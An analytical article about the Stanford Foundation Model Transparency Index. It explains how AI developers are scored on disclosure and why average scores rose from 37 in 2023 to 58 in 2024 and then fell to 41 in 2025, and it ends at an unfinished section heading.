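# The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023–2025: why AI developers' scores rose and then fell

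## How the index scores a company, and what it found in 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building, evaluating and distributing their main foundation model. Foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models run the index with colleagues at other universities, including Princeton and MIT. They have published three editions, with average scores of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

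The three averages were not produced in the same way, so they may not mean that the industry opened up within seven months of its first grading and then closed again. The set of companies changed each time. In 2024 the companies began to write their own disclosure reports for the team, and for 2025 the team revised its criteria. To judge how much of the rise and fall reflects what companies chose to tell the public, readers need to know how the index scores a company.

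Most measurement in AI tests what models can do or what harm they might cause. Wan, Klyman and colleagues argue in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that companies need measuring too, because their decisions shape the technology. Testing a model also can't reveal many of the things the public might want to know. For example, prompting GPT-4 won't reveal how much the people who rated its answers were paid.

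In 2023 the team's more immediate worry was that developers were telling the public less than before. In its March technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware, its training compute and how its dataset was built. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leads, credited the successes of deep learning in the 2010s to the open sharing of datasets, models and code, and saw many top labs abandoning that practice in the 2020s (Lazzaro, 2023, *AI’s big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*).

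### From disclosures to a score

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), the first edition, scores companies on 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about disclosure worth one point each. The team drew them from research on AI and from public debate about earlier digital technologies. Thirty-two upstream indicators cover what goes into building a model: training data, the people who produce and label that data, computing power, and energy. Another 33 cover the model itself, including its size, its capabilities and risks, and how the developer evaluated those. The other 35, the downstream indicators, cover how the developer distributes the model, what it forbids users to do, and what effects the model has once it is in use.

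The team then chose ten companies to score. It wanted developers of the most influential models, with a mix of startups and large companies, and of closed models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It considered only established companies, which it could score again in later years. For each company, the team chose one flagship model, the one it judged most prominent or capable, and scored what the company disclosed about that model and the practices that applied to it. OpenAI was therefore scored on GPT-4 and got no credit for Whisper, a speech model it had released with open weights and a good deal of documentation. Hugging Face's flagship was BLOOMZ, which came from a research collaboration the company had led, and its score was later disputed.

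Team members then searched each company's website and ran a set of reproducible Google searches, counting only what the developer itself had made public by September 15, 2023. The developer had to state the information outright in its documentation or point to it explicitly. Kevin Klyman, a lead co-author, explained in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that if the search found nothing on an indicator, "then the company hasn't been transparent about it." That is a fair rule for measuring public disclosure, but a company can lose points for a badly organized website as well as for withholding information.

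Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator, recording a 0 or a 1, the source, and a justification. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 decisions (10 companies on 100 indicators each) and disagreed on 148. Two people who each awarded points at random in 37% of cases would still agree about 53% of the time (0.37² + 0.63² ≈ 0.53). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It was 0.67 here, which statisticians conventionally call substantial.

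The two scorers settled their disagreements by discussion. Some arose because one scorer had overlooked a document, which discussion could fix. Others arose because the scorers interpreted an indicator differently, and another pair might have reached a different decision. The scorers disagreed on about 15 decisions per company on average, so a gap of a point or two between neighbors in the final ranking means very little.

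Before publishing, the team sent each company its 100 scores with sources and justifications and gave it two business weeks to object, using only information that was public by the same September date. All ten companies replied. Eight contested specific scores, an average of 8.75 each, and gained an average of 1.25 points. AI21 Labs and Google contested none, according to Lazzaro. In total, the companies made 70 challenges and gained a net 10 points, which raised the ten-company average by one point. "In a few cases, there was some info we had missed," Bommasani told IEEE Spectrum. More often, according to Bommasani and colleagues, the rebuttals exposed misunderstandings about what an indicator meant, and the team tightened the definition.

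A developer's final score is the number of indicators it meets. Each indicator counts equally, but some topics carry more weight because the team divided them into more indicators. A developer can earn seven points on compute but only two for giving outsiders access to its training data.

### One indicator in full: wages

Indicator 14 reads: "Are the wages for people who perform data labor disclosed?" Data labor is the human work behind a model's data, such as labeling training examples or producing the hostile test prompts that developers use to control a model's behavior. The indicator covers this work at every stage of development.

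A developer earns the point for wages by stating what its data workers are paid or that it does not pay them. The team gave no credit for vague statements, so a promise of "fair pay" without figures would presumably fail. Of the ten developers scored in 2023, only Anthropic (for Claude 2) and Hugging Face (for BLOOMZ) earned the point. Hugging Face probably earned it because volunteers supplied data for BLOOMZ. Meta scored 0 on wages, although it had disclosed where in its data pipeline it used human labor and what instructions the workers received.

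The size of the wage does not affect the score. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a developer that discloses paying one cent an hour gets the point, while one that pays $20 an hour without publishing the figure does not. The same rule applies across the index. A company that discloses enormous energy use, or a training set full of copyrighted books, scores as well on those indicators as one that discloses low energy use or no copyrighted books. The researchers defend this approach by saying that their role is to bring out the facts, while regulators or lawmakers decide what has to change. According to Stanford HAI, a company can also earn the point on some indicators by explaining why it will not disclose the information. The team recognized that companies could collect points with trivial facts and well-worded refusals, and that careless readers could mistake a high score for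 good conduct.

Other indicators are much stricter. The one on compute usage requires developers to disclose the number of arithmetic operations used to build the model, to one significant digit. No developer earned that point in 2023, although several had published enough for an outsider to estimate the figure or put an upper bound on it. By contrast, every developer got a point for saying whether its model takes text or images as input. The scores therefore don't distinguish a near miss from no disclosure at all, or the bare minimum from a full account. When the scorers thought a developer deserved half a point, they usually rounded up, which suggests that the 2023 totals tend to be too high.

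### The 2023 results

| Developer | Flagship model | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
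| Cohere | Command | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Meta came first with 54 points and Amazon last with 12. Of the 100 indicators, 82 were met by at least one developer and 71 by more than one. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that most of the missing disclosure was feasible, since for nearly every item, at least one competitor already disclosed it. That seems right for change logs and usage policies, but it is less convincing for the indicators that only open-weight developers met, because those companies had already decided to release their models' weights.

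Developers scored lowest on the upstream indicators. They earned 17% of the available points on both data labor and compute, and most developers scored below those averages. BLOOMZ's developer earned six of the twelve points awarded for data labor, while the other nine developers together earned six of a possible 63. On compute, Meta and Stability AI earned eight of the twelve points awarded. No developer earned a point for describing the people whose work ended up in its training data, or for giving the copyright or license status of that data.

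Impact, the part of the downstream group that covers a model's effects in the world, scored lowest of all, at 11%. No developer reported how many people its model affected, or in which countries or industries, and none disclosed a way for people to seek redress for harm. All the points came from two indicators. Five developers disclosed some means of monitoring use, and the three open-weight developers got credit for a count of applications built on their models. The team admitted that this credit was generous, because the count covered only applications hosted on Hugging Face's platform.

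Developers also told the public more about what their models could do than about what might go wrong. They earned 62% of the points on capabilities, 24% on risks and 26% on measures to reduce those risks. Eight of the ten demonstrated their model's capabilities, but only Cohere demonstrated its model's limitations.

Developers of open-weight models took three of the top four places, and most of their lead came from the upstream indicators. Open-weight developers met 53% of these, while closed developers met 9%. On the other 68 indicators, OpenAI scored 41 and Meta 40. *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), which announced the index, notes that many downstream indicators should favor closed developers, who usually run the service through which customers reach the model and can see how people use it. It found no substantive difference between open and closed developers on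 the downstream indicators.

The average score of 37 became the baseline for later comparisons. Because it covers only ten companies, it is sensitive to which ones are included. Without Amazon, it would have been almost 40.

### What the companies said

The team had promised to keep its correspondence with the companies private, so the arguments behind those 70 challenges are not public. The companies said little publicly in October 2023. IEEE Spectrum contacted several of them, and none replied by its deadline. According to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023), Meta declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond.

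Amazon spokesperson Nathan Strauss told Axios in response that Titan Text was still in private preview and that it was "premature to gauge the transparency" of a model before general release. This objection is partly fair, because companies normally prepare a change log, a policy for retiring old versions, user documentation and a feedback channel for a public launch, and Amazon scored 0 on all of them. But a developer knows the size of the training data and the compute used once training ends, even if the model has not been released. If Amazon had earned every point for model updates, documentation, user interface and a feedback channel, its total would have risen from 12 to 20, one point below Inflection.

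## The 2024 rise: what companies disclosed when asked

The second edition, published in May 2024, kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding each point. This time, the team asked each developer to write a transparency report stating what it disclosed on every indicator, rather than searching for the information itself. Developers could include facts they had never published, and the team then made the finished reports public.

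Stanford CRFM's *Plans for v1.1 of the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives the reasons for the change. Developers now chose their own flagship models, so they had less cause to dispute the choice. They could no longer complain that the team had overlooked a public document. The team also hoped that asking companies directly would lead them to release information they had never considered releasing. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) adds that the open-ended web search had been costly.

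The team wrote to the leadership of 19 companies, and 14 of the companies sent reports in February 2024. Cohere and Inflection, which the team had scored in 2023, declined, and 01.AI, Databricks and xAI also did not take part. Six of the 14 were new to the index: Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Writer.

Two researchers scored each report independently, as before, and agreed about as often (on 85.3% of decisions). After seeing their initial scores, companies now had several weeks to discuss them with the team by email and video call, rather than two weeks to object based on public facts. They could also disclose more information to gain points, so a company could look at each point it had missed and decide whether it was worth the disclosure.

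### How much of the rise was new information

The average score was 57.93. Adept scored lowest, with 33. The highest score, 85, went to StarCoder, a code-writing model from Hugging Face, the software company ServiceNow, and BigCode, a research collaboration the two companies support.

Changes in which companies took part explain little of the 21-point rise in the average score. The eight developers in both editions rose from an average of 39 to 58, a gain of 19 points. Most of the other two points come from Cohere and Inflection, which scored 34 and 21 in 2023, not taking part in 2024. The six new companies lowered the 2024 average very slightly.

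Those eight developers improved unevenly. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Hugging Face and its partners 32, and Amazon 29, while the other five gained an average of eight.

The team marked every disclosure that had not been public when the process began. On average, developers gave new information on 16.6 indicators but earned 14.2 points from it, because some of it fell short of the standard. AI21 Labs, for example, wrote that its contracts barred it from publishing its protections for data workers, although it could show them to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The team recorded this as a new disclosure but gave no point.

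Without the information that companies released during the index process, the 2024 average would have been about 44, compared with 37 in 2023. Those disclosures therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the rise.

Some of the other seven points reflect the different set of companies, rather than information that companies had published on their own initiative since October. Five of the eight returning developers also entered a different model, with different documentation. Anthropic, for example, moved from Claude 2 to Claude 3, and Hugging Face from BLOOMZ to StarCoder. And some of the "old" information may already have been public in documents that the 2023 search missed.

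### Same model, different score

Three developers were scored on the same model in both 2023 and 2024, which makes their scores easier to compare. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 with Jurassic-2, Meta from 54 to 60 with Llama 2, and OpenAI from 48 to 49 with GPT-4.

Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the published report on Jurassic-2, shows that the company's 50-point rise came almost entirely from what it chose to reveal in 2024. By a count of the report's entries, 47 of the company's 75 points rest on disclosures marked as new. The other 28 are close to the 2023 total of 25 and similarly distributed, with none upstream, 13 for the model and 15 downstream, compared with 0, 11 and 14 the year before.

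Some of the disclosures were substantial. AI21 Labs now earned 21 of the 32 upstream points. It disclosed that Jurassic-2 has 60 billion parameters and that it trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from sources including filtered web pages, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Building the model took eight weeks and about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, using 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPUv4 chips. The company estimated that this used between 570 and 760 megawatt-hours of energy.

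Other points took less effort to earn. AI21 Labs earned six by stating that something did not exist, such as a filter for harmful training data or inquiries from governments. It earned another six by pasting nearly the same paragraph, about how it monitors customers and handles violations, under six indicators.

The report also contains a contradiction. Under data augmentation (adding material such as machine-generated text to a dataset), AI21 Labs wrote that "no data augmentation is involved." Under human labor, it wrote that outside organizations worked on the augmentation phase of its data pipeline. Both answers earned a point, so a rise in points is stronger evidence that a company said more than that the public now has an accurate account.

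AI21 Labs still did not disclose the copyright status and licenses of its training data, or the wages and locations of its data workers. It answered five impact indicators for Jurassic-2 with the same passage, which mentioned thousands of applications, millions of users and customers in more than 30 countries. The team found the passage too vague to earn a point on any of the five.

AI21 Labs' *AI21 Receives a Top Score on Stanford University Transparency Index* (2024) attributes the company's high level of disclosure to customers' requests for more transparency. The announcement also uses the score as a selling point, listing the lower scores of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to CIO Dive, other developers also told the index team that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. Some said they already told customers more than they could tell the public.

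OpenAI, by contrast, made only one new disclosure in response to the same questions, about detecting machine-generated text. It said it had withdrawn an earlier detection tool for lack of accuracy, which implied that it could not detect GPT-4's output. The index awards that point even to a company that admits it has no such mechanism. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the report on GPT-4, still lists the size of the training data as undisclosed, and the scorers' note quotes OpenAI's reference to the "competitive landscape." Asking seems to have prompted disclosure from companies that had never got around to it or saw a commercial advantage in it, but it did little where a company had already decided to keep something secret.

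### Where the gains lay

The rise was spread almost evenly across the three groups of indicators, with 7.6 points from upstream, 7.2 from downstream and 6.1 from the model group, but progress varied widely within them. The table shows the share of available points earned on nine topics by all ten developers in 2023 and all 14 in 2024.

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model behavior policy (what the model may and may not do) | 23% | 69% |
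| Compute | 17% | 51% |
| Data labor | 17% | 50% |
| Capabilities | 62% | 89% |
| Training data | 20% | 34% |
| Usage policy | 44% | 57% |
| Measures to reduce risks | 26% | 31% |
| Impact | 11% | 15% |
| Access to training data | 20% | 7% |

The gain on compute is the most impressive because it required companies to publish numbers they had previously kept private. Six developers disclosed new information about how much computation they had used, an indicator on which no developer had scored in 2023. Four disclosed new information about energy use, and two about carbon emissions.

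One of those two was Writer, an American startup. It reported training its model, Palmyra-X, on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days. It said the training took 8.2 × 10²³ operations, used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Outsiders can check figures like these against each other. Writer reported a total of 910,000 chip-hours, but 1,024 chips running continuously for 74 days would total 1.8 million, so either the chips were idle about half the time or one of the figures is wrong.

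Model behavior policy had the largest gain in the table, but Bommasani and colleagues call this a "relatively light lift" because companies only have to say whether they have such a policy and how they enforce it.

Much of the data labor score came from three developers (Microsoft, Mistral, and Hugging Face with its partners) that said they used no data labor from outside their own organizations. That answer satisfied all seven data labor indicators, so the three earned 21 of the 49 points awarded. The other 11 developers earned 36% of their available points, which is still double the 2023 figure. Some of the increase reflected new information. Aleph Alpha, for example, disclosed that it employs all its data workers itself, in Germany and under German labor law. But of the developers that reported using outside workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them.

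A few developers accounted for the improvement on training data. Hugging Face and its partners earned every available upstream point and were the only ones to score on who created the data, its copyright status, its licenses and the personal information in it. Six of the 14 developers earned two or fewer of the ten points for training data.

Access to training data was the only topic on which the share of points fell. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the fall to legal risk, since a company that opens its dataset may face claims over copyrighted, private or illegal material. That risk is real and probably explains why so few companies give access at all, but it is less certain that it explains the fall, because so few points were involved. The topic has two indicators, and developers scored four points in 2023 (20% of those available) and two in 2024 (7%), both for StarCoder. One developer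 switching to a different model could have caused the whole drop.

Developers scored slightly higher on impact than in 2023, but none of the 14 earned points for the number of people affected, the industries or countries where people used the model, or usage statistics. They earned all their impact points on the other three indicators, which cover monitoring of use, the number of applications, and redress for harm. A developer can earn the redress point by reporting that it offers no redress. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers often don't know how people use their models, because the companies that build products with the models don't pass that information back.

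### Did the index cause the change?

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement. In one sense this is hard to dispute, since the team asked 14 developers for information and all 14 gave some that had not been public before. Companies might have published part of it anyway, particularly for new models, but that explanation is less convincing for Jurassic-2. AI21 Labs had not published that model's training details in 2023, and released them just as it was bringing out a newer model.

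To test whether the 2023 ranking itself had put pressure on companies, the team borrowed a method from research on face recognition. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that systems from three companies performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that those three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies that the first audit had not covered still had large ones. Public criticism appeared to have led the three named companies to improve.

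The six developers scored for the first time averaged 57.5, about one point less than the eight that the team had ranked in 2023. If embarrassment over the 2023 scores had driven the disclosures, those eight should have scored much higher than the newcomers. The small gap suggests that the team's request for information affected disclosure more than the earlier ranking did.

This comparison is weak, however. The newcomers had no 2023 scores, so nobody knows how much they had improved. They could also read the published criteria and see how the first ten companies had scored, which may have had some of the same effect as being ranked themselves. Three of the six newcomers had open-weight models, compared with three of the eight returning developers, and developers of open-weight models tend to score higher. The groups are also so small that removing one company, Adept, would reverse the result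 by raising the newcomers' average to 62.

The study also had no comparison group of companies that the team did not ask for reports. All 14 developers volunteered, and companies willing to fill in a 100-item report are probably more open than those that refused. Governments were pressing for disclosure in the same months. The White House and the G7 had recommended that developers publish transparency reports, and the EU was writing disclosure requirements into its AI Act. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies rarely explain why they change their practices.

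In 2025, Wan and colleagues judged that the 2024 edition had affected companies more directly than the first, because companies had set up internal processes to produce their reports. Some also improved their own documentation. AI21 Labs published its first model card (a standard summary of a model) for Jurassic-2, and Aleph Alpha and Stability AI made significant changes to theirs. Other facts were published only through the index. For example, the Jurassic-2 report cites only the index process for the model's training compute and energy use.

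## The 2025 fall: new criteria, new companies and withdrawn information

The third edition covered 13 developers. Their average score was 40.69, about 17 points below the 2024 average. In their 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Wan and colleagues caution that the criteria, the set of companies, the way the team gathered information, and the flagship models had all changed at once. The team had released no fourth edition by early December 2026, so the 2025 scores remain the latest.

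| Developer | 2025 flagship model | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 | Author of 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
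| Amazon | Nova Premier | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 32 | – | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | – | – | 26 | – | Index team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | – | – | 14 | – | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | – | – | 14 | – | Index team |

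The 13 scores total 529, for an average of 40.69. In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but their table lists different scores, and only those fit the average. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. The other 12 developers averaged 36, about the same as the ten developers scored in 2023.

### Which companies the team scored

Nine of the 13 developers in the 2025 edition had also been in the 2024 one. Their published scores averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025. That fall of about six points is roughly a third of the drop in the overall average. The rest came from companies leaving and joining the index, as this breakdown shows.

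| Group | Average score | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 | – |
| The nine that stayed, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 developers in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The five developers that left, including Microsoft and the partnership behind StarCoder, had averaged 62.6. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The team had good reason to add them, since leaving out China's leading developers would have made the industry look more transparent. Their results are evidence of how little the industry discloses, but the four had no earlier scores, so their results can't show whether it used to disclose more.

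Six developers appear in all three editions. Their average score rose from 35.8 in 2023 to 53.8 in 2024, then fell to 43.0 in 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon accounted for most of the remaining gain, finishing 41 and 27 points above their 2023 scores. The other four (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 44.5 in 2023 and 38.3 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI went from the highest scores of the six in 2023 to the lowest in 2025.

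### New and stricter criteria

Even the nine-company comparison is between scores on two very different tests. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index, the team kept only nine unchanged from the previous version, adapted 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote 55 new ones. The index now has 34 upstream indicators, 30 for the model and 36 downstream.

Some of the adapted indicators set a higher standard. The old criterion on capabilities accepted "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities." Wan and colleagues thought it useless for a company to disclose that its language model was capable of "text generation," so the new criterion requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically trained for in the later stages of building the model. Seven of the 13 developers did so.

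The capabilities topic shows how much new criteria can change a score. Developers earned 89% of the available points on it in 2024 and 40% in 2025, though 12 of the 13 still published test results for their models. Most of the lost points came from two other requirements. The first was to release the code and prompts outsiders need to rerun the tests, which only AI21 Labs and IBM did. The second was to disclose how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, which no developer did.

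Disclosing wages used to earn a point by itself, but wages are now part of a broader indicator. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which prints the criteria alongside Meta's answers, shows that a developer that discloses what its data workers earn gets credit only if it also discloses the main countries they work in and what protections they have.

The same document shows that a score can understate what a company disclosed if the answer is not in the required form. Meta disclosed that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. It got no point for compute because it did not give the number of arithmetic operations, and none for energy because it gave the chips' power rather than the energy they used. Yet multiplying Meta's two figures gives about 5,200 megawatt-hours, a reasonable rough estimate of that energy.

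Other revisions made points easier to get. For many kinds of data, developers now need to name only their five largest sources. They can also earn a point by stating that they lack a piece of information and naming the company that holds it. Clearly explaining that a contract forbids disclosure generally earns the point too. AI21 Labs gave a contractual reason of this kind in 2024 but received no point.

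The net effect of these changes is unknown. Wan and colleagues do not report rescoring the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 criteria, and for the nine unchanged indicators they give examples but no company totals. The new questions about such things as a model's cost, its water use and the developer's organization chart probably lowered most scores, because few companies had ever published this information.

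### Who wrote the reports

Companies were also less willing to take part. The share of contacted developers that wrote their own reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% (seven of 23) in 2025. To avoid leaving out the most important of the others, the team wrote six reports itself from public documents, much as it had in 2023 (Stanford CRFM, 2025). For example, it took the answer on data sources in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* from the document that Anthropic had released with Claude 4.

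The seven company-written reports averaged 54 points and the six team-written ones averaged 25, partly because a company can report facts about itself that no search would find. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only company-written reports earned any points, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones.

The companies that declined to write their own reports may also be more secretive in general. To check, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a developer can meet only by making something public, such as the model's weights, its terms of use or a change log. The team could find this material no matter who wrote the report. Developers that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. If report-writing explained the whole gap in overall scores, these two averages should have been about equal.

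If the same ratio held across all 100 indicators, the six developers would have averaged about 41 instead of 25, and general secrecy would explain a little under half of the gap. This estimate is very rough because all 13 developers earned the points for terms of use and a change log, which leaves only four indicators that separate the two groups. One of those four, open weights, is as much about choosing to release a model as about disclosure.

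Poor searching probably explains little of the gap, at least upstream. Besides searching themselves, the researchers had an AI agent built on Claude 4 search the same kinds of public sources. The agent found additional relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information that the researchers had found on eight. The researchers checked its findings and decided every score themselves. Most of the additions were downstream. On upstream topics, the agent added information on only one indicator for every two companies, which suggests that the missing information about data and compute was not public. For Alibaba, the agent and the researchers each missed information on 16 indicators that the other had found, so Alibaba's score may be the least certain of the 13 companies' scores.

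The experiment also makes it more likely that the 2023 team, which had no such agent, missed public documents, because researchers searching by hand in 2025 overlooked a good deal of downstream material.

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the changes in their scores reflect changes in both disclosure and method. Anthropic lost only five points. After receiving its initial scores, it engaged extensively with the Index team while companies could still correct or add to their entries. Mistral lost 37 points, including all 15 it had earned on upstream indicators. Seven of those 15 had come from its 2024 statement that it used no outside data labor. In 2025, the seven data labor indicators no longer existed in the same form, and Mistral submitted no report in which it could repeat the statement.

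The fairest comparison the totals allow excludes Anthropic and Mistral and covers the seven developers that wrote their own reports in both years. Their average score fell from 56.0 in 2024 to 54.1 in 2025. This is a small drop on a harder test, although IBM's rise offset much of the decline among the others.

### Facts that companies stopped disclosing

Wan and colleagues compared what developers had disclosed on the same subjects in the two years. This comparison can show whether a company disclosed less than before, which total scores can't.

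AI21 Labs is the most surprising case, because it had gained 50 points in 2024 by answering questions like these. That year it disclosed the size of Jurassic-2's training data, the compute and energy used in training, and an estimate of carbon emissions that ranged from 2 to 300 tonnes. It disclosed none of these for its 2025 flagship, Jamba 1.6. On environmental impact, it referred instead to its compute providers' sustainability programs. It still described its hardware, but less exactly. It had previously given separate counts of Nvidia and Google chips, and now reported about 1,500 processors, some 60% of them from Nvidia.

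OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the computing provider for GPT-4 but named no provider for o3. Nine of the 13 developers disclosed their provider, and Wan and colleagues consider this an especially easy fact to publish. OpenAI also wrote less about how it enforces its usage rules. Its GPT-4 documentation described human reviewers, automated detection, and penalties ranging from a warning to a ban. The o3 document was much sparser, and the passage Wan and colleagues quote says only that the model can refuse to generate an image if a prompt may break the rules.

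For Llama 2, Meta had published a technical report that listed the kinds of behavior it restricted, including help with crime, hateful content and unqualified medical or legal advice. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and no such list anywhere else. It also stopped disclosing the stages and objectives of training and the instructions it gives to people who create training data. In 2024 it had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours, but not the number of chips.

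These three cases are the best evidence that disclosure declined. All three companies wrote their own 2025 reports, so the gaps can't be due to the team failing to find information. They can't be due to new subjects either, because the team had already asked about training data, compute providers and model behavior in 2024.

These cases compare different models, however. AI21 Labs, OpenAI and Meta declined to publish the kinds of facts about their newer models that they had disclosed about Jurassic-2, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The earlier disclosures are still public, but for someone who wants to understand the systems now in use, the loss is much the same as if they had been retracted. The cases show that companies stopped disclosing some kinds of information. They don't show how much was lost overall, because Wan and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not count every disclosure lost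 or gained.

Mistral changed its strategy, moving from an open-weight flagship in 2024, Mistral 7B, to a closed one in 2025, Medium 3. It therefore lost the point for open weights. The switch may also have lowered its score indirectly, because developers of open-weight flagships have outscored the others on upstream indicators in every edition.

A document released months after a model counts much the same in an annual score as one released on launch day, so some lapses don't appear in the scores. Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

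### Two companies that disclosed more

The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell by six points, mostly because Meta and Mistral lost 66 points between them. The other seven gained a net 11 points. IBM rose by 31 and Writer by 16, while OpenAI fell by 14 and AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each fell by between two and nine.

IBM earned all 34 upstream points. It was the only developer to name the sources of its licensed data, to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and to give outside organizations access to that data. IBM also estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, of which $4 million was for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer, the only other company to disclose a cost, put its own cost at $7–8 million, most of it for compute.

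IBM's score may have risen partly because it filled in the form better. The index team supplied an example answer for each indicator for the first time, and almost all of IBM's entries follow the format of those examples. IBM's disclosures are still real, but other companies could have gained points the same way.

Of the 16 points Writer gained, 11 were in the downstream domain. It earned every point for usage data, although Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM told the team that they lack key information from the businesses that deploy their models. At least some of Writer's usage points therefore seem to come from the rule on missing information, which credits a company for saying clearly what it doesn't know. A regulator can use such a statement to decide whom to ask, but the public learns nothing from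 it about how people use the model.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers ask harder questions, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks. This fits what developers said in 2024 about their customers. But pressure from customers can't be the whole explanation, since Amazon, which they put in the same category, scored 39.

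### The most opaque topics

Stanford HAI says the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects on society. The table gives the average share of points earned on the relevant topics, first for all 13 developers and then without IBM and Writer. The second set of averages is calculated from the published topic scores.

| Topic | All 13 developers | Without IBM and Writer |
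|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data (size, languages, subject matter, access) | 15% | 5% |
| Usage data | 25% | 13% |
| Compute, energy and emissions | 26% | 12% |
| Impact | 29% | 18% |
| How the developer acquired its data | 31% | 22% |

Eight developers earned nothing for the properties of their training data. Only five disclosed even its size.

Six developers released new figures for training compute in 2024, but only IBM and Writer stated the amount in 2025, so much of the earlier progress disappeared. Ten of the 13 developers published nothing on the energy use, carbon emissions or water use involved in building their flagship models. Wan and colleagues add that developers were most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most compute to train, so the public knows least about the models likely to have the greatest environmental impact.

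A year later, in December 2026, Ritchie (2026) urged AI companies in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* to publish how much compute they use to train each model. Ritchie noted that companies already have this figure and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently called for openness.

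## Objections from companies and from researchers, and the replies

The index team approached 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and 16 of them did not write a report. Wan and colleagues list three of the reasons they heard, without naming the companies. One company did not see itself as an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for firms that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

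The claim about business customers is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Lack of time is more believable, because companies had four weeks, or up to six on request, to answer 100 questions and clear the answers internally. But Writer and AI21 Labs, both startups, took part, while Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

### Why companies withhold information

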